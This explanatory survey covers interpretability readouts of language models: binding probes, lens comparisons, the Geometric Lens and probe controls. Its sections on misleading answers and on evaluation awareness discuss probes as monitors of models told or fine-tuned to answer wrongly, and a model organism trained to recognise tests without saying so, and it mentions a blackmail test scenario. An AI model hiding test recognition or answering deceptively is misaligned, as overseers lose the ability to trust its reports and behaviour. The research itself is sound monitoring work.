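In lists of 20 groups, the positional signal controlled the answer near the beginning and end. In the middle, the lexical and reflexive signals mattered more, and the positional signal accounted for only about 20% of answers. Many of the other answers came from neighbouring groups. The pattern held in nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. A mathematical model combining all three signals predicted the next-token probabilities with 95% agreement.

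The model needs the reflexive signal for questions such as "Who loves tea?" Attention only covers earlier text, so the activation at "Tim" can't contain "tea", which comes later, and the model can't search the names for one associated with tea. It must first obtain a pointer to Tim and then use it to retrieve the name. The answer "pie" could also mean that the copied activation already contained the finished answer, but a separate test supported the pointer explanation.

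Gur-Arieh and colleagues relate this to the "lookback" described in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025). In a lookback, the model stores information about a group of entities at one token, along with an address. A later token holds a matching pointer, which attention uses to find the address and retrieve the information. In the strictest version of binding identifiers, by contrast, the activation at "Thailand" contains only a country and an identifier. If the last token of a group also contains information about the other members, a readout might recover Bob from "Thailand".

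Finding an order label doesn't show that the model uses it. The blogger jackransome, in *Gradient descent finds parametric manifolds*, trained probes on the labels involved in lookbacks and found an interpretable geometric pattern at one stage of the process, but interventions showed that the pattern had no causal role.

### The current entity and the previous one

After "Alice is tall. Bob is cool", the activation at the end of the second sentence may contain both traits. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, found that models represent the entity under discussion and the one before it in different formats, which they call slots. In a simplified version, let M be a matrix that converts a description into the format for the previous entity:

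activation = M(Alice + tall) + (Bob + cool).

Swapping the traits changes the activation by (M − I)(cool − tall), where I is the identity matrix. This change is zero only if both formats represent the difference between the traits in the same way. A single activation can therefore distinguish the two pairings, as long as the readout accounts for both formats.

To find the formats, Bogdan and Lindsey gave Qwen3-32B 10,000 descriptions of eight characters, in which each character had one of 15 traits. They trained a probe with several sets of weights and let it learn which set to use for each character at each position. With one set, the probe identified 29.7% of traits, averaged over all characters described so far. Two sets raised this to 47.0%, and four to 56.3%. It was almost perfect for the current character, strong for the previous one, and poor for most earlier ones, except the first.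 The weights for the current and previous characters were nearly unrelated (correlation 0.11).

The model uses the second format for some questions but not others. Bogdan and Lindsey changed the activations at Bob's tokens, where the model also represents Alice as the previous character. This change affected the model's answer to "Who came after Alice?" and whether it reported a conflict between neighbouring characters' traits. The change had almost no effect on whether the model said anyone was tall, or on whom it named as the tall character. For those questions, the model relied on Alice's own tokens.

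A probe trained on the current format may miss Alice's height at Bob's tokens. A readout that merges the formats may list "tall" there, and a reader could easily attribute it to Bob. Bogdan and Lindsey warn that people could mislabel SAE features for the same reason, since they usually name a feature after the text immediately around it.

Some sentences force two bindings onto one token. In "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks", the word "food" must be bound to both Alice preparing and Bob consuming. Qwen3-32B was barely above chance at identifying who prepares or consumes what, and several much larger open models often failed. Even 75% accuracy would not show that a model handles both bindings, because it could get that score by storing one binding per object and guessing the other. Most models were nearly perfect when each relationship had its own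 sentence. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro mostly succeeded on the original sentences too, but the test doesn't show whether they store both bindings at "food" or spread them over neighbouring tokens.

### Propositional probes

*Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) presents a readout that returns whole statements, such as LivesIn(Alice, Laos). The readout first finds the concepts, then uses the model's binding information to pair them.

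The first stage has one probe each for names, countries, foods and occupations. At every token, each probe returns either an item from its list or nothing. The second stage assigns each country, food or occupation to the name with the highest binding score.

Suppose the binding part of each activation has two numbers: (1, 0) for Alice, (0, 1) for Bob, (0.9, 0.2) for Paris and (0.1, 0.8) for Rome. The inner product of Paris is 0.9 with Alice and 0.2 with Bob, while that of Rome is 0.1 with Alice and 0.8 with Bob. The readout therefore returns LivesIn(Alice, Paris) and LivesIn(Bob, Rome). If we swap the cities in the prompt, their binding parts should also swap, and the readout should return LivesIn(Alice, Rome) and LivesIn(Bob, Paris).

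The difficult part is finding the binding directions in a real model. Feng and colleagues used Tulu-2-13b, whose activations have 5,120 numbers, and proceeded as follows:

1. Take a passage with two people and two countries, and move the identifiers of both pairs to their midpoint. The model can no longer match them, so the right country gets a probability of about one half.
2. Add a small vector x to the first person and subtract it from the second. Do the same with another vector y for the countries.
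3. Measure F(x, y), the average probability of the right country. It rises if the model treats x and y as matching identifiers.
4. Calculate how the effect of x depends on y. If F(x, y) is approximately ½ + xᵀHy, the matrix of these second derivatives is H. Keep its 50 strongest directions.

The binding score is a weighted inner product of two activations within those 50 directions. The method tests directions that need not occur in the training passages, which helps the readout work on different kinds of text. Swapping only the components of two people's activations within the 50 directions also swapped their countries in the model's answers, so these directions causally affect binding.

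Feng and colleagues trained the concept probes on simple template sentences about two people. They tested the readout on stories that another language model had written from the same facts, and on Spanish translations of those stories. Each text contains six statements. The overlap in the table is the number of correct statements returned, divided by the number of distinct statements in the readout and the answer key combined.

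| Text and condition | Probes: overlap | Probes: all six right | Model's answers: overlap | Model's answers: all six right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Templates | 0.99 | 97% | 1.00 | 100% |
| Stories | 0.90 | 55% | 0.98 | 93% |
| Spanish stories | 0.78 | 26% | 0.78 | 40% |
| Stories, with an instruction to answer the opposite | 0.90 | 55% | 0.48 | 4% |
| Spanish stories, after fine-tuning to answer wrongly | 0.68 | 9% | 0.00 | 0% |

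Binding scores should be compared with an overlap of about one third, which a readout would get if it found every concept but assigned everything to one person. Three of its six statements would be right, and its list and the correct list would together contain nine different statements. With random directions in place of the binding directions, the probes scored 0.33 on templates and 0.32 on stories, so the binding directions made a large difference. Many of the remaining errors come from the concept probes, since the food probe found the right set of foods in only 58% of Spanish stories.

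### When the model's answer is misleading

The last two rows of the table are the best evidence that such a readout could be useful for monitoring. Instructing the model to answer the opposite made its answers much less accurate but barely affected the propositional probes. Fine-tuning the model to give wrong answers about Spanish text made the probes somewhat less accurate, but they still recovered many of the statements.

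The model had therefore encoded the passage correctly even when it answered wrongly. However, neither change altered the facts in the passage. A person or another model could have extracted the same statements from the text, so the experiment doesn't show that the probes can reveal a belief that differs from the text.

In a third test, the passages linked people's occupations to their genders indirectly. One passage places a nurse in Singapore and a CEO in Canada, then states that the person in Singapore is male and the person in Canada is female. A model may call the CEO male because of the stereotype. The binding scores between "CEO" and the two gender words were much less biased than the model's answers, but they were still biased, so some of the bias seems to affect the binding itself. A propositional probe can't correct for that, because it reads the pairs as the model formed them.

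### Closed lists and word order

The propositional probes can recognize only the 60 names, 16 countries, 41 foods and 14 occupations on their lists. They also infer the relation from the type of attribute, so they treat any country as a place of residence. They can't distinguish "Alice lives in France" from "Alice left France", or liking apples from hating them. The binding score is also symmetric, so even if it correctly linked the two people in "Alice hired Bob", it wouldn't show who hired whom.

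With three people, the binding score did not clearly separate the second from the third, although swapping the binding part of their activations still worked. Feng and colleagues suggest that the 50 directions include some unrelated to binding, or miss some that are related. Later work found that order is an unreliable signal in the middle of long lists, which is another reason to expect problems with larger groups.

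Long descriptions between a name and its country did not make the probes less accurate. The probes also handled "Alice and Bob live in France and Germany respectively". They did worse when the text introduced Alice and Bob, then gave the country of "the latter" before that of "the former". They got both countries right in 44% of these cases, compared with 25% for random pairing and 0% for pairing by order. In most of the failures, the probes assigned both countries to one person, and requiring a different person for each country raised the score to 76%. So the binding directions seem to reflect both the meaning of the sentence and the order of the names. The same may be true of the model itself, because its own answers were very inaccurate on "Alice, unlike Bob who lives in Germany, lives in France".

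*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) describes a small subspace with a separate cell for each combination of an entity and a relation, from which the model retrieves the attribute. A monitor that reads the cells could in principle distinguish where Alice lives from where she works, even if both answers are cities. The method also recovered the right gender in the example with the female CEO. But the subspace's position shifts from one context to another, and although the shifts follow a consistent pattern, a monitor would have to account for them before it could read the cells in a new kind of text.

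## What it means for two readouts to disagree

In Dawlah and colleagues' sentences about a doctor and a lawyer, a probe on the full activation could recover who treated whom, but a probe on the J-space component mostly couldn't. A full-activation probe might therefore identify the doctor as the one acting, while the J-lens returns an unordered list that includes "doctor" and "lawyer". These outputs differ but are compatible, because the list doesn't indicate who did what.

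Two readouts disagree if they read the same activation and their results for the same claim cannot both be right. To check this, a researcher has to specify the layer, token position and concept the claim concerns, and whether the concept is supposed to be encoded, sayable, used or about to be output. Several reported differences between readouts disappear once the claim is specified.

Even when two readouts make the same kind of claim, they usually conflict because one mentions a concept and the other omits it. A lens ranks every token and never rules a concept out, so the researcher has to choose a cutoff, such as counting a concept as present if it is among the top ten tokens. Suppose a lens lists a concept in 60% of the cases where the activation contains it and in 2% of the cases where it doesn't, and the two cases are equally likely beforehand. If the lens lists the concept, the probability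 that the activation contains it is 60/62, or about 97%. If it doesn't, the probability is 40/138, or about 29%. If two such lenses made their errors independently and only one listed the concept, the probability would be about 92%. So when two lenses disagree, it is usually more likely that one missed the concept than that the other listed it wrongly.

A readout can also be correct to omit content that the model didn't work out this time. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) had four open models complete facts that depend on an unstated intermediate, such as Spain when the question is the capital of the country where the Sagrada Família stands. They measured how often the J-lens ranked a word for the intermediate among the top 100 tokens, minus the same rate for an unrelated control. The scores were 0.48 to 0.79 when the models answered alone. When a coordinator told the models what to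 answer, they no longer needed to work out the intermediate, and the scores fell to between 0.00 and 0.04 in three of the four, although the question was still in the text.

### Differences that are not disagreements

The most common kind of apparent disagreement is between readouts that measure different things. For the Claude prompt with "Mars" as the unspoken intermediate, the J-lens shows "Mars" at layers where the tuned lens shows the final answer, "red". Both can be right, because the activation may contain a representation that would make the model say "Mars" in many contexts, along with enough information to predict that the answer in this context will be "red". *Understanding AI from the Inside* makes a similar distinction, associating the logit lens and the tuned lens with predicting the next token and the J-lens with influence on outputs. In practice the logit lens falls in between,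 since it also shows "Mars" in the later of these layers.

A probe tests whether activations encode information, while an intervention tests whether the model uses it, so their results can seem to conflict. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, Davide and Collovà (2026) gave the Italian model Minerva-7B questions that presuppose a falsehood. A probe trained on 640 prompts detected the truth with 77% accuracy at layer 10 of 32, but removing the probe's direction from the activations restored none of the correct answers. Removing the J-lens direction for the falsehood restored 11 of 25. They conclude that the model's output doesn't depend on what the probe detects.

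That conclusion goes further than the test allows. Removing a falsehood takes away a competitor of the correct answer, but removing a signal of truth may take away support for it, so there was little reason to expect the correct answers to return, whether or not the model used the signal. Removing the J-lens direction for the true answer restored no correct answers either. The probe's 77% is still good evidence that the information is encoded, and the interventions don't contradict it.

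Two readouts can also show the same content as different tokens. In the blackmail scenario, the template lens shows "blackmail" where the J-lens shows "black" and "ext". With a Chinese prompt for the opposite of "small", the J-lens and the logit lens both show "opposite" and then either "big" or "large". A test that requires identical top tokens would count "big" and "large" as a disagreement.

Two readouts can also seem to disagree because they come from different layers. In their main experiment, Ni and Zou used the J-lens and the logit lens to read the activations of models that had given in to scripted agents unanimously insisting on a wrong answer. In layers 52 to 55 of Qwen3.6-27B, which has 64 layers, the J-lens scored 0.22 for the original intermediate and the logit lens scored 0.00. At layer 62, the J-lens scored 0.73, and the difference between the lenses was 0.06, too small to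 distinguish from zero. Comparing the logit lens at layer 54 with the J-lens at layer 62 would show a large difference, most of it due to depth.

Readouts at neighbouring tokens can differ just as much. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a test in which Claude copies an unrelated sentence about a painting that "hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits and working out 3² − 2. The J-lens shows fruit at "ook", a piece of "crookedly", and the answer, "seven", at "on". When one of the two tasks was visible at a token, the other was visible there only 9% of the time, compared with 29% in a shuffled control. A readout that lists only fruit and one that lists only "seven" could therefore both be accurate if they come from different tokens.

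### Agreement between lenses, layer by layer

Anthropic's researchers compared the logit lens, the tuned lens and the J-lens on ordinary text in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They measured how often two lenses had the same top token and how far apart their full probability distributions were. They also used cosine similarity to compare the directions that the lenses assign to each token.

| Share of layers completed | J-lens and logit lens | Tuned lens compared with the others |
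| --- | --- | --- |
| 0–33% | Directions nearly perpendicular; top tokens almost never match | Directions about 0.9 similar to the logit lens's, but top tokens almost never match either lens |
| 38–58% | Similarity of directions rises to about 0.7; top tokens rarely match | Top tokens rarely match |
| 62–92% | Lists become steadily more alike | Lists remain different from both |
| Last few layers | Lists match | Lists match |

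In the first third of the model, none of the three lists seems to be meaningful, so we can learn little about the model from their lack of agreement. The directions of the logit lens and the tuned lens are very similar in these layers only because the tuned lens's matrix stays close to the identity, so their similarity is also less informative than it looks.

In the layers from 38% to 58%, the two directions have a cosine of 0.7. Its square is 0.49, so about half of each direction's squared length is orthogonal to the other. With many thousands of tokens to rank, that is easily enough to change which one comes first. On the Mars prompt, the logit lens shows fragments such as "vah" and "valea" in these layers, while the J-lens shows "color". For the amino-acid sequence of a fluorescent protein, the J-lens shows a coherent series of ideas, the logit lens mostly noise, and the tuned lens the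 next letter of the sequence.

After about 62%, the logit lens begins to show useful intermediates too, and the tuned lens becomes the one that differs. Its lists sometimes include the intermediates but rank predictions of the output above them. This happens in some layers with "Mars", with "big" for the Chinese prompt, and with "nine" for 3² − 2. A comparison of top tokens would count these cases as disagreements, while a comparison of top-ten lists might not.

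### Finding intermediates and predicting the next token

Two lenses can disagree layer by layer and still get similar overall scores. For example, in Anthropic's comparison on prompts with known intermediates, the J-lens led the logit lens only narrowly on two-step facts. The scoring counts an intermediate as found if it reaches the top k tokens at any layer, then averages over values of k. A lens that shows "Mars" only at 70% of the model's depth can therefore score as well as one that has shown it since 45%. These two lenses nearly agree on whether the model represented Mars at all, but disagree on when it did.

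The ranking of the lenses reverses when the task is to predict the model's next token. The J-lens then does worst. Its accuracy is near zero in the early layers, rises slowly through the middle layers and jumps in the last few. Anthropic's researchers don't consider this a defect, because they didn't design the J-lens to predict the output.

A replication on GPT-2 seems at first to contradict the J-lens results. The J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium, where its advantage at the remaining layer was within rounding error. In the early layers of GPT-2 small, the J-lens typically ranked the target in the thousands, while the logit lens ranked it in the top 43.

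The target in this test was the token to which GPT-2 gave the highest probability of coming next. The J-lens also lost this comparison on Claude, so the two results agree. At "webs" in "the animal that spins webs is", for instance, a lens that ranked "spider" first would find the intermediate but do badly in the GPT-2 test, where the target would probably be "is".

A second test in the replication is harder to dismiss. It measured the probability that each lens gives to the tokens one to five places ahead. This test should suit the J-lens, because its matrix includes effects on later positions. At layer 9 of the small model, the J-lens was worse by 8 to 9 nats, so it typically gave these tokens a probability 3,000 to 8,000 times lower than the logit lens did. In the medium model, the gap was about 5 nats for the nearest token and 7 for the furthest.

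The logit lens's advantage in predicting the next token may partly reflect how common the tokens are. Upcoming tokens in ordinary text are often commas or words like "the", and a lens can score well by ranking them highly. When the replication removed a term that both lenses share and that partly tracks word frequency, the logit lens's median rank for the next token at the earliest layer went from 43 to 910. But the J-lens's rank also got much worse, from 2,759 to 40,992, and it still did worse than the logit lens at every layer. The small sample used for fitting, at first 30 passages and later 150, is an unlikely explanation, since a J-lens fitted on ten prompts was better than the other lenses at finding intermediates in Claude.

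The J-lens is therefore a poor predictor of GPT-2's text, including text a few tokens ahead. No one has tested whether it can find intermediate steps in GPT-2. It may fail to, because GPT-2 models are tiny by current standards and nobody knows whether models of that size hold intermediate steps in a form that can be put into words. A test on GPT-2 could contradict the Claude results only if it used questions that have known intermediate steps and that the model answers correctly.

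### Why there is no single rate of agreement

An agreement rate depends on how the researcher compares the two readouts. Suppose one lens gives "red" a probability of 0.40, "Mars" 0.10 and "planet" 0.05, and another gives "Mars" 0.35, "planet" 0.20 and "red" 0.05. If all other tokens have lower probabilities, the lenses disagree on the most likely token but agree on which three tokens are most likely.

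| Question | First lens | Second lens | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What is the top token? | red | Mars | No |
| Is "Mars" in the top three? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is the probability of "red" above 0.3? | Yes | No | No |
| Is the probability of "Venus" above 0.3? | No | No | Yes |

The last row matters most in practice, because nearly any two readouts agree on things that neither detects. If two readouts each gave a positive result at random for 2% of activations, they would agree on 96% of them.

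This helps explain the very high agreement between the logit lens and the tuned lens in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the Li and colleagues who tested Patchscopes on athletes' sports). The team studied when a model settles on an answer while it is still writing out its reasoning. At the end of each written step, they checked whether a readout of the activation favoured the correct answer. The two lenses gave the same result for 99.2% to 100% of steps, depending on the model and problem set. In Claude's middle layers, by contrast, the two kinds of lens rarely had the same top token.

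Differences between the models may explain some of that contrast. But Li and colleagues' test had only two possible results, while a top token can be anything in the vocabulary. They also tested for the final answer, which the tuned lens learns to predict, rather than an intermediate like "Mars", which it tends to skip. The high agreement is weak evidence for their view that the logit lens introduces no systematic bias. The tuned lens uses the same unembedding matrix and starts training as a copy of the logit lens, so the two could easily share an error.

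Patchscopes is more independent, because it uses the model's own later layers to read the activations. Over 8,864 steps, it agreed with the logit lens 75.6% of the time in the middle of the model and 74.7% at the last layer. Nearly all the disagreements were in the same direction. In the middle layers, Patchscopes alone favoured the correct answer in 24.4% of steps, and the logit lens alone did so in 0.0%. The same middle-layer figures would also result if the logit lens never favoured the correct answer there and Patchscopes did so in 24.4% of steps.

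Li and colleagues conclude that the logit lens is conservative and misses some of what Patchscopes finds. The one-sided pattern fits that explanation, but it would also appear if Patchscopes reported information that the activation doesn't contain, since the reading model can supply information it learned in training.

The last-layer figure supports a different explanation for part of the gap, which is that the two readouts measure different things. At that layer, the logit lens gives the model's actual next-token prediction, so it can't be wrong about what the model predicts next. If Patchscopes still favours the correct answer there, it must be measuring something else, such as what the model would answer if asked at that point. The two readouts can both be right, for example when a model in the middle of a calculation has already computed the answer but its next word is "Then".

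The direction of disagreements is informative even in small samples. Davide and Collovà compared verdicts from the J-lens and the logit lens at four depths and found 10, 5, 4 and 2 disagreements. The ten in the early layers split 6 to 4, which is consistent with both lenses being mostly noisy there. The four in the layers where the J-lens works best all went the same way, which suggests that one lens is more sensitive in those layers. However, if either direction were equally likely, all four would still go the same way one time in eight.

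The choice of threshold can also change the result. Ni and Zou report, at three thresholds, how often the J-lens found the original intermediate in models that had given in. The scores are again relative to a control.

| Model | Top 10 | Top 100 | Top 500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.12 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

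A researcher using a cut-off of ten would conclude that three of the four models had dropped the intermediate, but at a cut-off of 500, all four seem to retain it to some degree.

The cut-off also affects whether the two lenses appear to disagree. With a top-100 cut-off, the J-lens clearly beat the logit lens on the first three models. When Ni and Zou dropped the cut-off and compared the rank of the right intermediate with that of the control, the difference between the lenses disappeared for Qwen3.6-27B and slightly reversed for Gemma. In Qwen3.6-27B, the J-lens ranked the right intermediate about three times higher than the control. Suppose the J-lens ranks Spain 90th and the control 270th, while the logit lens ranks them 900th and 2,700th. Both lenses favour Spain by the same factor, but only the J-lens has it in the top 100. The J-lens is better for a person who reads lists, but the two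 lenses are equally good for a program that compares two candidates.

The choice of layers also affects this comparison. For Qwen3.6-27B and Llama, Ni and Zou picked layers where the J-lens had done better on a separate set of facts, so it was likely to have some advantage. For Gemma, they picked layers without looking at the logit lens. The two lenses scored almost the same on Gemma when the model answered alone (0.82 and 0.78), but differed more after it gave in (0.24 and 0.05).

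### What a probe can find and a lens can miss

Let J be the J-lens's matrix. If Jp is zero, adding p to the activation does not change any token's J-lens score before normalization. Suppose one number in the activation records whether the text is in the past tense, and the matching column of J is zero. The J-lens scores then do not reflect the tense, but a probe that reads only this number would always identify it correctly.

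A model can still use such a number. A past-tense signal might raise the score of "walked" in one text and "sang" in another. The J-lens averages over many texts, so it would spread this effect over thousands of verbs, and none of them would stand out. The score of the word "past" might not rise, because the model rarely needs to output that word to write in the past tense.

Most of what a model represents about a concept seems to lie outside the J-space. In the experiment where Claude thinks of a sport and names it, the J-space component largely determined what Claude said, but it accounted for a median of only 6% to 7% of the variance of a concept's vector. Because length scales with the square root of variance, this component is about a quarter as long as the whole vector. A probe trained to recognize the concept can use the whole vector, including the part outside the J-space.

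Anthropic's researchers found the same pattern when they asked Claude about injected thoughts. When they added only the J-space part of a concept's vector, Claude named the concept nearly as often as it did with a pure J-lens direction. Adding the rest of the vector rarely made Claude name it, even at several times the strength. So a probe could detect the injected concept in an activation while Claude reported nothing, and neither result would be wrong.

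For reasoning, the part of a vector outside the J-space matters more than the part inside it. The researchers built a vector for each unspoken intermediate without using the J-lens. The vector for China, for example, was the average activation over prompts that hint at China in different ways and ask different things about it, minus the average for all intermediates. The part inside the J-space accounted for roughly 10% to 15% of the variance. They swapped one intermediate for another in 90 two-step questions and counted how often the answer changed to match.

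| What they swapped | Answer changed to match |
| --- | --- |
| J-lens directions for the two words | 60% |
| J-space part of the vectors | 61% |
| The rest of the vectors | 28% |
| The rest, with the J-space part held at its original value | 6% |

The drop from 28% to 6% suggests that later layers can convert content from outside the J-space into a sayable form. A probe may therefore detect China at a layer where the J-lens doesn't, and the J-lens may detect it a few layers later. The two readouts would then be detecting successive stages of the same process, even though they would appear to disagree at the earlier layer.

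An experiment on grammar shows the difference between using a property and naming it. Claude read a passage whose next word needed to be an adjective. When asked to predict that word, Claude chose the adjective "unacceptable", but neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared in the J-lens's top ten anywhere in the passage. When Claude was asked what part of speech would come next, words for "adjective" appeared at three positions. The same thing happened with the past tense. In four further examples, covering British spelling, formality, tone and whether a clause needed a plural, Claude's predictions always respected the property, but its name appeared at few or no positions until the researchers asked for it.

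The passage was identical under both instructions, but the activations differed because the instruction came first and attention could carry information from it into the passage. The change in the J-lens readout therefore probably reflects a real change in the model. But the J-lens can't show that Claude was already using the property before anyone asked about it, so it would be wrong to conclude from the empty list that Claude hadn't noticed the tense.

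In another experiment, a probe and the J-lens gave opposite results. The researchers showed Claude some JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was Python. They did the same with tense, parts of speech and capital letters, using 24 texts for each. The instruction typically raised the name of the imagined property in the J-lens by several standard deviations, but a probe for the property itself stayed within about one standard deviation of its usual value. Text that really had the property moved the probe by three to six standard deviations. For example, a sentence that really was in the past tense raised the tense probe by six, while "past" stayed far down the J-lens ranking.

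The probe is right about whether the code is Python, and the J-lens is right about whether Claude is thinking about Python, but either gives the wrong impression if used for the other claim. The readouts disagree partly because the researchers had removed the J-space component from the probe. An ordinary probe might also have responded to the instruction, and someone relying on it could mistake an imagined property for a real one.

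### Evaluation awareness

"Evaluation awareness" is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Anthropic's researchers compared two ways of reading it from activations, using transcripts from Claude Opus 4.6. In one, a language model checked a natural language autoencoder's descriptions for signs that Claude suspected a test. The other was a J-lens score based on the words "fictional" and "simulation", measured against 100 unrelated words.

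The autoencoder flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions, or 0.2%. A J-lens classifier that never flagged anything would have agreed with it 99.8% of the time. Anthropic's researchers avoided this problem by reporting the AUC, which doesn't depend on how rare the flags are and was 0.853, where 0.5 is chance. The two readouts are clearly related, but both could respond to artificial wording even if Claude hadn't recognized a test.

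Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, tested readouts against a label that doesn't come from another readout. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the sign § in its answer whenever it recognizes a test, without mentioning the test in its written reasoning. They then used activations from before the sign to predict whether it would appear. None of the methods they tried was reliable, including ten probes, 22 ways of scoring the J-lens, and activation oracles. The activation oracle had an AUC of 0.632. The median for the J-lens was 0.531 with one list of words and 0.717 with another, so whether the J-lens looks worse or better than the oracle depends on the word list.

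Some of the differences between these results may come from the claim being tested. With a prompt that reminded the model of its trained identity, the § sign appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but in only 5.0% of answers to HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. Donnelly and colleagues' label therefore mostly tracks whether a prompt looks like an exam question. The words "fictional" and "simulation" better describe a staged scenario, such as the blackmail test, so a readout that detects staged scenarios could be accurate and still score badly against the § label. Timing could also matter, because a readout taken early in the prompt may come before the model has recognized anything.

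### A conflict over "Russian"

The clearest candidate for a real disagreement concerns the English message that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered in Russian. The user writes that they are drinking vodka at 3 a.m. while their mother sleeps in the next room. According to the natural language autoencoder, Claude represented the user as Russian from the start of the message, before the word "vodka". An AI agent checked this claim with the J-lens at the same layer, using the top 25 tokens at each position it examined. The agent found no words specific to Russian before "vodka" and concluded that the claim was false.

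Here the text, the layer and the concept are the same, so most of the usual explanations for a disagreement don't apply. The two readouts still don't directly contradict each other, because the J-lens only failed to list "Russian". That omission is weak evidence against the claim that the activations encoded something Russian. It is stronger evidence against the claim that Claude was ready to call the user Russian, and if the autoencoder's description is taken to mean that, it may be a confabulation.

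The test score can't show which readout was right, because Anthropic's researchers took the correct answers from the autoencoder study. The J-lens agent lost points for disagreeing with the autoencoder even if the autoencoder was wrong. The faulty training examples behind the Russian reply make it plausible that Claude could link an English message to Russian without any cue in the text, but they don't show that it had done so before it reached "vodka".

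## How a disagreement can be settled

To decide whether the autoencoder or the J-lens was right about "Russian", a researcher needs something to check them against. Unlike a translation, a readout has no original text to compare it with, so it isn't obvious that it can be right or wrong. One proposal from July 2026 is that every activation has exactly one correct label, which follows from the model's weights. If so, a single calculation would settle every disagreement.

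### The Geometric Lens

The proposal comes from Ma and Wolfinger (2026), in *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*. They object that other lenses depend on outside choices, such as the training text for the tuned lens or the target prompt for Patchscopes. Their Geometric Lens depends only on the model. The argument for it has five steps:

1. A network made of piecewise-linear parts divides the space of activations into regions. Within each region, the rest of the network computes one linear function, possibly plus a constant.
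2. The unembedding matrix divides the space of final vectors into cells, one for each token. A cell contains the vectors for which its token scores highest.
3. Without attention to other tokens, every activation in a region ends up in the same cell. That cell's token is the region's label.
4. Attention to other tokens can move an activation into a region with a different label. Its present label is therefore the one it would reach if all further attention to other tokens stopped.
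5. This label is what the activation means.

The lens reads an activation by running it through the remaining layers, with every attention head attending only to the current position, and returning the top token.

Piecewise linearity holds for networks that use ReLU, a function that sets negative numbers to zero. Most current models use smooth functions instead. They also normalize their vectors, a step that isn't piecewise linear and that the proof leaves out. Ma and Wolfinger respond that a ReLU network can imitate a smooth one arbitrarily closely on a given set of texts. But cutting attention produces vectors that ordinary text wouldn't, and a network that imitates the model closely on ordinary text may not do so on those vectors.

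The lens doesn't need piecewise linearity, though, because any procedure that turns an activation into one token divides activations into groups by token, however curved the boundaries are. A linear region can also have more than one label. Suppose that throughout some region, the score of "spider" equals the activation's first number and the score of "ant" is zero. The function is linear, but the top token changes from "ant" to "spider" where the first number passes zero. Splitting the region at that point gives each part a single label, but that label comes from running the network, and the geometry adds no further reason to believe it.

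Cutting attention removes the context and also increases the current token's contribution. A head's attention weights sum to 1 and normally spread over all the tokens so far, but the Geometric Lens gives the current token the full weight. If that token would normally get a weight of 0.1, its contribution becomes ten times as large. A token ordinarily gets the full weight only when it is the first in a text, so the lens shows the result of a calculation that the model almost never performs.

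The lens also omits any effect an activation has on later tokens. In "the animal that spins webs is", a "spider" component at "webs" matters mainly because later positions can attend to it. Without that attention, the lens can at best return a likely next word at "webs". At the end of the prompt, the lens would return "eight" if the remaining layers turn "spider" into "eight", as they may. The lens is a reasonable way to find what the model would output next from this activation alone, but finding intermediate concepts is a different task.

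Limiting each label to one token is the most serious problem for names and relations. "Black hole" can't be a label, and the activation at "Davis" gets only one label however many facts it contains. A unique label can also be wrong. The logit lens also returns exactly one top token, has no settings and uses only the model's weights, so when it disagrees with the Geometric Lens, uniqueness is no reason to prefer either method.

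The Geometric Lens can still be useful. Ma and Wolfinger gave four models prompts like one where Marseille and Lyon have swapped names and the model must say which city the Louvre is in. Most models gave a misleading city more than 90% of the time. At layer 20, the Geometric Lens returned the real city in 6% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and city, and it always did at least as well as the logit lens and Patchscopes. But Ma and Wolfinger's scoring method relies on the assumption that the model represents the real city at that layer, and they ran no interventions to check this. They also left out the J-lens because it depends on a sparsity level and its decomposition isn't unique. Both points are true of the J-space component, but the J-lens's ranked list involves no sparsity level.

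### Questions with definite answers

An activation can lack a single true meaning and still have many definite facts about it. A researcher can settle each of the following questions, at least in principle:

| Question | How to settle it |
| --- | --- |
| What will the model output next? | Run the model |
| Does the activation encode the tense of the text? | Train a classifier and test it on new texts, with controls |
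| Could the model name the animal? | Add a question after the text |
| Does the answer depend on "spider" at this layer? | Replace "spider" and see whether the answer changes to match |

Adding a question after the text doesn't change the earlier activations, because attention only covers earlier tokens. But the model may infer the animal only while processing the question, so a correct answer doesn't prove that it had done so before.

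Each readout is correct as a report of its own calculation. The J-lens gives the tokens with the highest J-lens scores, and the Geometric Lens gives what happens when attention stops. Researchers can make a disagreement between them testable by stating each claim without mentioning the readout and deciding beforehand which result would count against it. For example, they could replace "The J-lens ranks 'spider' first" with "The model's answer depends on a representation of a spider at layer 23", which could turn out to be false.

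### Controls

A probe can succeed by learning the task from its training labels instead of finding the answer in the activation. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, test for this by giving each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears, then training the same kind of probe to predict it. The model can't have computed these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorized which word goes with which label.

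Selectivity is the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and its accuracy on random labels. If a probe identifies parts of speech with 97% accuracy but also scores 92% on random labels, its selectivity is only 5 points, and memorization could explain most of its success. If it scored 60% on random labels, the same 97% would be much better evidence that the activations encode parts of speech. Comparing selectivity as well as accuracy can change which activations look most informative. In the language model ELMo, probes on the first layer were slightly more accurate at identifying parts of speech, but probes on the second layer were substantially more selective.

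Low selectivity makes this probe poor evidence that the information is present, though the information may still be there. Even a highly selective probe doesn't show that the model uses the information.

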